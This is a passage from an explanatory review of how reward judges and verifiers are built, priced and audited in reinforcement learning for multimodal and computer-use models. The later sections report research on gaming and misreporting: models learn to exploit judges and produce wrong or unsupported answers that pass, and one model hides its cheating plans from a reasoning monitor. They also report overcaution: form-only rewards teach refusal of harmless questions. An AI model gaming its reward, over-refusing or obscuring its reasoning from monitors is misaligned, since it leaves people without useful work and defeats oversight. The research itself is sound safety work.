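A scripted check inspects the state of the computer instead of the screenshots. If the task is to add a total to a spreadsheet, the script opens the saved file and reads the cell. Running the script takes little compute, but someone has to write it and anticipate every acceptable way of doing the task. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, comes with such scripts.

Writing scripts becomes impractical when a model keeps generating new tasks. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, ACuRL, in which GPT-5 writes 256 new tasks per round for each application. The agent's results in one round determine the difficulty of the next, so nobody could write the scripts in advance.

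People can judge almost anything, but slowly. If a person needs two minutes per attempt, 2,048 attempts take 68 hours. People also disagree. In *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators checked descriptions of images, video and audio claim by claim. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio. The team kept only the samples on which all three agreed, which removed about 24% of the samples. Such labels therefore can't be used to test how well a model judges cases on which people disagree.

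### Auditing a judge of computer use

ACuRL judges attempts with CUAJudge, a system that uses a general model. CUAJudge first lists the task's key requirements, then selects informative screenshots, and then decides whether the agent met each requirement, citing a screenshot or action as evidence. It also compares the first and last states of the computer, which reveals changes that are hard to spot in a long series of screenshots.

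The second stage calls a model for every screenshot, so its cost grows with the length of the attempt. For 107 attempts, this stage cost $2.00 with GPT-5-mini and $0.40 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, not counting the other two stages. CUAJudge's precision, the share of attempts it passed that were real successes, was also higher with Qwen3-VL-8B (70.3%) than with GPT-5-mini (65.6%).

Xue and colleagues found that CUAJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 93.7% of 288 attempts from their own training runs. On 1,444 OSWorld attempts by four other agents, its verdicts matched those of the benchmark's scripts 87.5% of the time.

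| Agent that made the attempts | Agreement with scripts | Precision | Share of real successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 87.5% | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| o3 | 89.4% | 42.1% | 50.0% |

Agreement is highest for o3, even though more than half of the o3 attempts that CUAJudge passed were failures. This is because o3 rarely succeeded. The three figures in its row imply a success rate of about 9%, so a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with the scripts 91% of the time. The same calculation gives a success rate of about 54% for the training attempts that people checked, where precision was 94.5%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate, especially early in training, when most attempts fail.

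Comparing the first and last states raised CUAJudge's overall agreement with the scripts only from 86.0% to 87.5%, but it increased the share of Claude Sonnet 4's real successes that CUAJudge recognised from 76.1% to 86.4%.

### A budget for one update

Suppose each update in a training run uses 256 tasks with eight attempts each, or 2,048 attempts. At the prices Xue and colleagues paid, looking through the screenshots would cost about $38 per update with GPT-5-mini and $8 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Over 225 updates, the length of three rounds of ACuRL, the totals would be about $8,600 and $1,700.

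Token counts show where the money goes. Assume that an attempt has 50 screenshots and that each takes up 1,500 tokens.

| What the judge sees | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per update |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 screenshots | 75,000 | 154 million |
| Five selected screenshots | 7,500 | 15.4 million |
| First and last screenshots | 3,000 | 6.1 million |
| Last screenshot only | 1,500 | 3.1 million |

Judging an attempt from only the last of its 50 screenshots cuts the reading by 98%, and for some tasks it is enough. But if the agent had to send one email, the last screenshot might show the inbox whether it sent the email once, twice or to the wrong person. Using five selected screenshots avoids many of these mistakes, but a model has to look at all 50 to select them. It therefore makes sense to have a small model select the screenshots and a larger one judge the attempt.

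Whether 154 million tokens is a lot depends on what the attempts themselves cost. Processing a token takes a number of calculations roughly proportional to the model's size $N$, so for $T$ tokens per attempt,

$$\frac{\text{cost of judging}}{\text{cost of sampling}} \approx \frac{N_{\text{judge}}\,T_{\text{judge}}}{N_{\text{policy}}\,T_{\text{policy}}}.$$

Suppose the agent writes 200 tokens at each of its 50 steps and stores its intermediate calculations so that it processes each screenshot only once. It then handles 85,000 tokens per attempt. A judge of the same size that reads all the screenshots uses 0.88 times as much compute as sampling the attempt, and a judge ten times larger uses 8.8 times as much. If the larger judge reads only the last screenshot, it uses 0.18 times as much.

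Judging looks better than this for two reasons. A judge can process all its input in parallel, while the agent has to generate one token at a time and wait for the computer to respond. Also, an agent that reprocesses its whole history at every step handles 1.9 million image tokens per attempt, and the judge's 75,000 are only about 4% of that.

Comparing attempts in pairs takes seven times as many tokens as scoring each attempt once. Eight attempts at a task form 28 pairs, so 256 tasks need 7,168 comparisons. Each comparison covers two attempts, which brings the total to about 1.1 billion tokens.

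Judging also doesn't have to hold up training. In ACuRL, starting the computers for a new step takes 5 to 10 minutes. A separate process starts them while the model is still updating, and another judges each attempt as soon as it ends. Together with faster management of the computers, this made training three to five times faster in early tests, though it doesn't reduce the fees.

### Rubrics and trained verifiers

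A rubric replaces one vague question, such as whether an answer is good, with several specific ones. In *Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the policy describes a driving scene and proposes what the car should do. The judge sees three moments from the car's cameras, the car's motion, the driving instruction and the policy's response. It answers five yes-or-no questions: whether the action follows the instruction ($a_1$), whether it is safe ($a_2$), whether the reasoning matches what is visible ($c_1$), whether it covers everything relevant ($c_2$), and whether it correctly explains the action ($c_3$). If the action follows the instruction, the score is

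$$s = 0.6\cdot\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} + 0.4\cdot\frac{c_1+c_2+c_3}{3}.$$

If it doesn't, the first term is 0. The weights matter as much as the questions, because under this formula an unsafe action can still earn 0.7 if every other answer is yes. For indoor robots, Zhou and colleagues instead give every unsafe movement a score of 0.

They first applied the rubric with Claude Opus 5, then trained a 2-billion-parameter model to reproduce its answers. The table gives each judge's correlation with human scores, where 1 is perfect.

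| Judge of driving decisions | Correlation with people | Time per attempt | 2,048 attempts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with the rubric | 0.85 | 20.92 s | 11.9 hours |
| Small model that writes its reasoning, then a score | 0.76 | 2.40 s | 1.4 hours |
| Small model that gives only the five answers | 0.82 | 0.07 s | 2.4 minutes |

The fast version generates no text and produces all five answers in a single pass. It is 300 times faster than Claude Opus 5 with little loss of agreement, although Claude ran as a remote service and the fast version ran on a local GPU. Sending 100 requests to Claude at once would cut its time from 11.9 hours to about seven minutes, but the developer would still pay for each request.

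The saving requires recurring human work. Experts reviewed cases where the judge and people disagreed, then revised the rubric or sometimes their own scores. These revisions raised the correlation between the judge's scores and people's from 0.67 to 0.85, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge throughout. The work has to continue as the policy changes. The first small judge reached a correlation of 0.72 on ordinary driving, but only 0.07 on the harder scenes that the team turned to next. After another round of revision and retraining, its successor reached 0.74 on those scenes.

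A model can also apply a rubric to its own work. For open-ended text tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria. Training continually improves its judgment with results from tasks that a program can check. Self-judging avoids running a second model, but the model still has to read every response, and comparing them in pairs means reading them repeatedly.

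### Verifiers that look things up

Some verifiers use tools before they decide. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for evidence and then choose the better of two long answers. It chose correctly 91.3% of the time on questions about general knowledge, science and medicine, compared with 58.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 without tools and 63.2% with them.

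Much of that gap may come from how the team built the data. A model wrote the better answer with a reference document and the worse one without it, and the team made the test pairs the same way as the training pairs. A judge could therefore learn to recognise the typical differences between the two kinds of answer. Training on the same data raised another judge of the same size, which didn't use tools, from 54.2% to 68.0%. Tools may explain the large gap that remains, but on two independent benchmarks OpenReward averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of a competing model without tools.

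*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check mathematics solutions in two passes. One follows the solution from the problem to the answer, and the other works back from the answer to check that it meets every condition. Both can run Python. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the model picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. An untrained model of the same size that reasoned before judging reached 72.4%, so most of the advantage over the large reward model comes from reasoning before judging.

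The smaller verifier doesn't necessarily use less compute. A conventional reward model reads a solution once and outputs a number, while this one goes through the process of writing a plan, running code and explaining its verdict twice. OpenReward and AgentV-RL judge only text, and a version for long attempts with screenshots would also have to read the images.

### Paying for a strong judge only when it matters

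A judge that uses little compute can decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on pairs of text responses in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their first judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that compares the two responses without generating text, and their stronger judge is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length.

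The method depends on recognising the right kind of uncertainty. Two responses may be almost equally good, in which case a stronger judge won't help much. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the cheap judge's training data, in which case it might. The second kind of uncertainty is measured by

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the cheap judge's numerical description of the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is large in directions that the training data covered poorly. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides.

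| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

On RewardBench, a test of nearly 3,000 pairs, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the possible improvement and took 55% of the time needed to send them all. The time saved is smaller than the share of calls avoided, partly because uncertain pairs are harder and DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on them. On a harder benchmark, where the faster judge was right only 68.0% of the time, sending 44.1% of pairs achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

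The gains in training were smaller. A chat model trained with only the judge that takes less compute won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised its win rate to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 28.5%.

OmniHallu applies the same idea to images, video and audio. In the full system, GPT-4.1 splits a description into separate claims, specialised models check each claim, and GPT-5.2 weighs their verdicts. A video description contains 5.6 claims on average, and three specialised models check each one, so a description needs about 17 calls to these models. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to label claims as supported or unsupported, or to abstain. If the verifier's confidence exceeds 0.85, the system skips the specialised models. This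 removed 66% of the calls to them, with what the team calls minimal loss of performance.

The experts limit what such a system can achieve. The full system scored 83.0 out of 100 for descriptions of images, 77.1 for video and 74.1 for audio. The system was built to detect errors in finished outputs. A policy in training would produce new kinds of error, and these might make the small verifier wrongly confident.

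### Checking less and reusing results

Attempts at the same task often make the same claims, so checking one claim can help judge several attempts. In the sales example, looking once at the March bar shows which of the eight attempts misread it. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose among answers when no judge can reliably score a whole answer. It lists which answers assert or deny each claim, then checks the claims most likely to change the choice, relative to the effort of checking them.

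In an idealised case, checking individual claims instead of whole candidates could greatly reduce the number of checks. Suppose 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and only one combination is right. Checking the six claims identifies it, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Real answers don't divide so neatly, and in tests on medical images the method helped only when the checks were reliable and separated the leading candidates. The method also fails when no candidate is correct, and on one of the four test sets, only 61.5% of questions had a correct answer among the 16 candidates. Using the method for training would require a further change, because GRPO needs a score for every attempt, not just the best one.

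Another way to reduce computation is to have the judge point to an error instead of describing it. OmniVerifier-M1 checks whether an image satisfies a written request and, if not, draws a box around the problem. During the verifier's own training, a program can score the box by its overlap with the correct box, while assessing a written explanation requires a second model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier both ways.

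| Form of the verifier's evidence | Time to score one answer | Time per training step | Score on ViVerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.021 ms | 8.13 min | 0.661 |
| Written explanation | 20.2 ms | 10.27 min | 0.662 |

The thousandfold reduction in scoring time shortened each training step by only 21%, because the verifier still has to generate its answers. Boxes therefore make training a verifier faster, but both methods barely improved its accuracy over the starting score of 0.650. Boxes also suit some errors better than others, since a missing object may have no obvious location.

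Storing tool results can save more. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect misleading news posts with nine tools, including web search and detectors of AI-generated images. Each tool takes only the post, so there are at most nine different calls per post. Before training, they had GPT-5-mini attempt each post five times and stored the tool results. These covered every call the model made during training, and the time per sample fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds.

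Li and colleagues stored tool results for the model in training to reuse, and a judge could do the same. If eight attempts concern one chart, a tool that extracts its text needs to run only once. This doesn't work for computer use, where each attempt ends with a different screen, or for tools whose results change over time. It also helps less with searches, because freely worded queries repeat less often.

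### Real robots

With a physical robot, judging an attempt may be the smallest part of the work. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and dealing with a spill or a broken part takes longer. Jiang gives the burden of running and resetting attempts as one reason why methods that work for visual reasoning don't transfer to robots.

If an attempt takes one minute, resetting the scene takes another, and a person needs ten seconds to label the result from video, labeling takes one-twelfth as long as the attempt and reset combined.

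| 2,048 robot attempts | Hours |
|---|---|
| Running the attempts | 34.1 |
| Resetting the scene | 34.1 |
| Labelling the results | 5.7 |

An instant, perfect automatic judge would save less than 8% of this time. Ten robots would finish the attempts and resets in about seven hours, but people would still have to do 34 hours of resetting in total. A second policy that puts the objects back could replace those people, although it would also fail sometimes and need its own judge. Judging would take a larger share of the time for a task that takes seconds to reset but is hard to assess. For example, a camera may not show whether a screw is tight.

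In a simulator, a program can restore the scene immediately and read the exact position of every object, so resets and labels take little effort. The driving experiments in *Verifine* avoid resets by having the policy propose actions for recorded scenes, without a car carrying them out. This makes attempts easy to run, but the judge has to predict whether an action would have been safe.

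## What happens when the judge is wrong?

A judge can accept a wrong attempt (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Random mistakes do fairly little harm to training, but mistakes that depend on a response's content do a lot, because the model can then earn more reward by producing more of the responses that the judge gets wrong.

### Random mistakes

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate, and suppose that both are the same for every response. If $r$ is the true result of an attempt, 1 or 0, the expected reward is

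$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = (1-r)\,a + r\,(1-b) = a + (1-a-b)\,r.$$

Like a baseline, the constant $a$ has no effect on the expected policy gradient. The factor $1-a-b$ shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the gradient keeps 70% of its size. If $a + b = 1$, as with the coin toss in *Spurious Rewards*, the reward carries no information about the right answer. If $a + b$ is greater than 1, training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

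Hard tasks are much more sensitive to judging errors than this formula suggests. The table shows how a judge with $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$ scores 10,000 attempts.

| Pass rate | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.001 | 8 | 200 | 4% |

At a pass rate of 1%, most rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the judge rejects 98% of wrong attempts. Eliminating false negatives would raise the share of rewarded attempts that are correct only from 29% to 34%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 80%.

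The false positives also make the task look more useful than it is. With a perfect judge, 7.7% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. About 20% appear to with this judge, which rewards a wrong attempt in most of those groups. GRPO further weakens the learning signal, because false positives increase the standard deviation it divides by. In large groups, the expected gap between the advantages of a right and a wrong attempt falls to 47% of what a perfect judge would give.

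Training can still succeed under these conditions, though the model needs many more attempts. The judge accepts a right response 40 times as often as a wrong one, and its mistakes are spread across many different wrong responses, so none of them gets much reinforcement.

### Mistakes that a model can exploit

A judge with a false-positive rate of 2% might accept each wrong response with probability 0.02, or it might always accept one kind of wrong response, which makes up 2% of the model's errors, and reject all the others. A test before training would give the same rate for both judges. Training can't raise the first judge's rate, but it can raise the second's towards 100% by making that one kind of response more common. If the second judge also rejects 20% of correct answers, the model gets more reward on average for that kind of wrong response than for a correct one.

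Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists three patterns in multimodal models. Two are guessing from language and relying on text in place of the image. Both lead to the problem described in an earlier section, where a model is rewarded for answers it gives without using the image. The third is exploiting weaknesses in the reward itself.

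The cleanest demonstration uses text only. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models with GRPO on school word problems. A fixed judge provided the reward after seeing the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the smaller model's results (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 held-out problems.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after 150 steps | Answers correct, before and after |
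|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Better judges took longer to fool and accepted fewer wrong answers by the end, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 16% of the small model's wrong training answers to accepting 47%. A typical wrong answer that it accepted gets every step right until the last, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

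Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judge had prevented that model from improving. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the best judge may have had another cause. However, it never collapsed to 9% when trained on the correct answers.

### Rewards for the right words

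Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem with images. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using three rewards:

- **Form only:** a score for the structure of the output, which strongly favours refusals.
- **Answer:** the same, plus credit for keywords from a reference answer.
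- **Answer and evidence:** the same again, plus credit for keywords that describe the image and a penalty for hallucinations.

A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family then judged how many of the trained models' responses were reward hacking.

| Share of responses judged to be hacking | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
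| Answer and evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Models trained with the form-only reward learned to refuse harmless questions. The smallest model refused 48.1% of deliberately ambiguous questions. Larger models did better, but the judge still preferred the starting model's response over the trained 32-billion-parameter model's in 54.9% of comparisons. When trained with the answer reward, the 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on average, but 26.4% of its responses got worse.

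Requiring evidence increased hacking at every size. The evidence was checked by keyword, which gives credit for mentioning an object even when the model describes it wrongly, so the requirement created a new way to earn reward. In a separate experiment with charts, Yao and colleagues had the 235-billion-parameter model check the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

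That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. The chart experiment also used the same large model for the reward and the evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from learning to produce answers that model scores highly. Humans did not check the hacking rates in either experiment.

The team also argues that training creates new failures, because hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen than among all responses. This comparison doesn't account for whether the starting model's response to the same question was already a hack, so it can't separate new failures from old ones that training made more rewarding.

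In a stress test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53%. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, had rates of 67% to 68%. They recommend GRPO when the reward is doubtful. But GRPO was also the slowest to learn the rewarded behaviour, so it may learn slowly from good rewards too.

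### Right answers with contradictory reasoning

A verifier that compares final answers correctly can still reward bad reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, describe a response that derives $X = -11$ but gives 10 as its final answer. The response earns full reward because 10 is the expected answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on visual reasoning questions and tested on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether each response's reasoning led to its stated answer.

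| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with consistent reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7 |
| Answer reward only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2 |
| With a process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3 |
| With a judge scoring each response | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5 |
| With a judge ranking the correct responses | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from correct answers that the reasoning contradicted or failed to support.

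The best method, the *groupwise ranking reward*, shows a judge all the correct responses in a group at once and asks it to rank them, with ties allowed. If $n$ responses are correct, and response $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its raw score is

$$\tilde s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1}.$$

Subtracting the average raw score gives a bonus between −0.5 and +0.5, which is added to the usual reward of 1. Wrong responses stay at 0.

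Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge ranks one of those four best, two equal and one last. Their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.79, +0.89, +0.89 and 0, while each wrong response gets −0.89. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the correct response ranked last. If more than half of the group were correct, a correct response ranked alone in last place would get a negative advantage.

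Ranking takes one call to the judge per group instead of one per response, and it doesn't require scores that are comparable across calls. It also provides a training signal when every response in a group is correct, which ordinary GRPO can't do. But in those groups the judge's ranking alone determines the update, so no other reward offsets its mistakes.

The judge here, gpt-oss-20b, receives only text. It can detect that a response derives −11 and then answers 10, but it can't check the derivation against the picture. If a response to the sales question read both bars five units too high and still got 15, it would look consistent to the judge.

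### When a model judges itself

Some methods avoid an outside judge by taking the model's most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, the error affects the advantages of the whole group. Suppose the eight answers to the sales question are again 15, 15, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 5. The most common answer is 10, so the three attempts that gave it get advantages of +1.29, and the two attempts that gave the correct answer, 15, get −0.77.

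Such mistakes aren't independent, so they don't average out within the group. Jiang shows that if a judge is right about each attempt with probability $q$ and its errors are independent, then when it gives different scores to a right attempt and a wrong one, it scores the right one higher with probability $q^2/(q^2+(1-q)^2)$. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, this probability is 98.8%. The guarantee no longer holds when errors within a group share a cause, as they do when the whole group is scored against one wrong answer.

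The answers a model generates for itself can also become less accurate as training continues. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these answers fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, a vision-language method, and from 79% to 63% for R-Zero, a text-only method. In both methods the model also learns to ask harder questions, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgment got worse.

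Chen and Pan (2026) separated these effects more carefully in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. They studied models that both generate and interpret images, and so can score their own images without a second model. They trained one such model, Scale-RAE, to generate images that its interpreting half rated as matching the prompt. In one condition, the judge was a frozen copy. In the other, the judge and the generator shared trainable weights, so every update to the generator also changed the judge.

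| After training, five runs each | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a test of prompt-following | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on DPG-Bench, a test with detailed prompts | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Judge's ability to rank good images above bad (0.5 is chance) | 0.812, unchanged | 0.630, down from 0.812 |

The model's scores for its own images rose in both conditions. The images stayed varied and realistic but departed from the prompts. For example, a white truck became a van. Freezing the judge kept it from degrading, but the model still exploited the judge's existing mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that sharing weights adds another risk, because the model can get a higher reward either by improving its responses or by making its verifier more permissive.

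A frozen judge also goes out of date. As the generator changed, the correlation between the judge's scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan refreshed the judge every 2,000 steps, using its own labels for the latest images. Each refresh helped briefly, but the judge's best correlation fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

### Refreshing the judge with outside information

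Retraining a judge should work better if the new labels come from somewhere other than the judge itself. In Kulkarni and Fazli's *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for questions about images and video, a separate 8-billion-parameter verifier scores how well the reasoning matches what is visible. Every 100 steps, the method retrains it to prefer the highest-reward attempt in a group to the lowest. Answer correctness dominates that reward, so the verifier can't promote a wrong answer just by giving its reasoning a high score.

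This protection is incomplete because the verifier's own score is one of the seven terms in the reward. When two attempts are equally correct, that score helps determine which one the verifier is trained to prefer. The full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVista from 68.4 to 73.8, but that gain also reflects other parts of the method, such as choosing how long to reason.

Chen and Pan instead use scores from outside models during training. Their method updates the judge along with the generator for 250 steps, then freezes the judge. Three outside models then score one sixteenth of the images, mostly those that a still-changing copy of the judge has begun to overrate. The frozen judge scores the rest at several levels of added noise, which makes its mistakes harder to exploit.

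| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 | Seconds per step, Scale-RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 49.5 | 73.0 | |
| Own judge, frozen after 250 steps | None | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.51 |
| Three outside models | All | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.38 |
| Own judge with simple outside checks | 1/16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.64 |
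| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.91 |

Results were worse when the three outside models scored every image than when they scored one sixteenth of the images. These models measure what people tend to prefer in pictures, which isn't the same as following the prompt, and heavy training against them seems to exploit that difference. Both generators are small, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the experiment tested image generation, not answering questions about images.

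### Panels, independent answers and hidden checks

A panel of different judges might catch errors that a single judge misses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on text-only word problems. A 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers and trained on its preferences among them. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%.

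Zhou then showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families. A panel that required all three judges to agree still accepted 55% of these answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge that wasn't used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. All the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a model that learns to produce plausible-looking answers fools all of them.

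Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked far better. When the instructions told the judge to recompute the solution and then decide, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, with the model's response visible in both cases. The explanation is simple. If the judge's answer is independent of the response, it can accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake, so

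$$a \le 1 - (\text{share of problems the judge solves}).$$

This judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits its false positives to about 7%. A version that solved each problem without seeing the response still had no false positives among about 380 wrong answers when it served as the training reward.

Having the judge commit to its own answer before it reads the response works well only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, this made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong, and only partly fixed an 8-billion-parameter one. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. For a chart, the judge could read the bars before looking at the response, but it would still accept a misreading that it shared with the model. If only 1% of attempts are correct, even a judge that accepts 97% of right answers and 1.2% of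 wrong ones leaves only 45% of accepted attempts correct.

The original failure was also unusually severe because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. If the model's accuracy is $p$, and the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of correct ones, the gap between the share accepted and the share correct is $a(1-p) - bp$. This gap can't exceed the model's error rate, $1-p$. When the model could reason and got about 84% of the problems right, the gap was 8.6 points instead of 73.5.

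Zhou detected the problem with a hidden check, a set of known answers that neither the model nor the judge ever saw. This is the most dependable way to detect a failing judge, but it doesn't repair the reward, and it requires some tasks with known answers. A check of 200 attempts also has a margin of error of up to 7 points. If a developer repeatedly picks whichever run does best on the hidden check, they gradually end up optimizing for the check as well.

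### When a bad habit spreads

When a model trains on many kinds of task, a flaw in one task's verifier can affect the other tasks, because they all update the same model. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) found that one weak verifier could harm a whole multi-domain run. The paper therefore uses separate verifiers for each domain and recommends testing each one on the kind of output that the domain produces. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics, but not when the task is to copy the text in an image. Training can still expose errors that developers did not think to test for.

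Penalising bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a reasoning model on text-only coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about its plans. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The same caution applies to rewards based on a model's reasoning about an image, because the model may learn to give a better explanation without changing how it reaches its answer.

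A model may also learn to pursue the reward in general, for example by working out what each verifier checks and supplying only that. This is harder to fix than any single trick.

More varied training could favour a habit of working out what the grader checks over narrower tricks. Suppose a run splits 1,000 attempts evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only ten attempts if there are 100. The habit could earn reward in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

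Developers of multimodal models often mix dozens of datasets and many verifiers in one run. By this argument, mixing tasks would make each verifier's flaws harder to learn but a general habit of looking for flaws more useful. However, the argument considers only how often a model could exploit flaws, and such a general habit may be much harder to learn than a single trick.

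## Can a model learn from a fixed batch of attempts labelled by outcome?

The methods described so far need new attempts throughout training, which can be expensive or risky. Someone has to reset the scene after each robot attempt, and a computer-use agent may send an email that nobody can unsend. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) adds that real applications run slowly and charge fees. However, there are often already thousands of recorded attempts by robots, agents and users, with known outcomes. Training on such a fixed collection, with no new attempts, is called *batch* or *offline* training.

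Ordinary training uses small batches of fresh attempts by the current model and discards each batch after an update or two. A fixed batch may come from an older model, a different model or a person, and training usually goes over it many times. The more the model changes, the less the batch shows about how it now behaves.

### Imitating the successes

The simplest method discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the successes. *UI-Mate* (2026) first trains a computer-use agent this way, keeping only attempts in which a check confirmed every required result, and then uses reinforcement learning with new attempts.

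If the successes come from the current model, this fine-tuning is the same as REINFORCE without a baseline. With scores of 0 and 1 and a pass rate of $p$, the policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,r=1\big].$$

The right-hand side is the pass rate times the ordinary fine-tuning gradient on successes. The equivalence is exact only for the first update, because after that update the recorded successes come from an older version of the model.

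Successful attempts alone are not enough to identify which of their features mattered. Suppose a small batch has five successes and 45 failures, and the robot happened to approach the cup from the left in all 50 attempts. Imitating the successes would teach the robot to approach from the left. A method that also used the failures would find no link between the direction of approach and the outcome.

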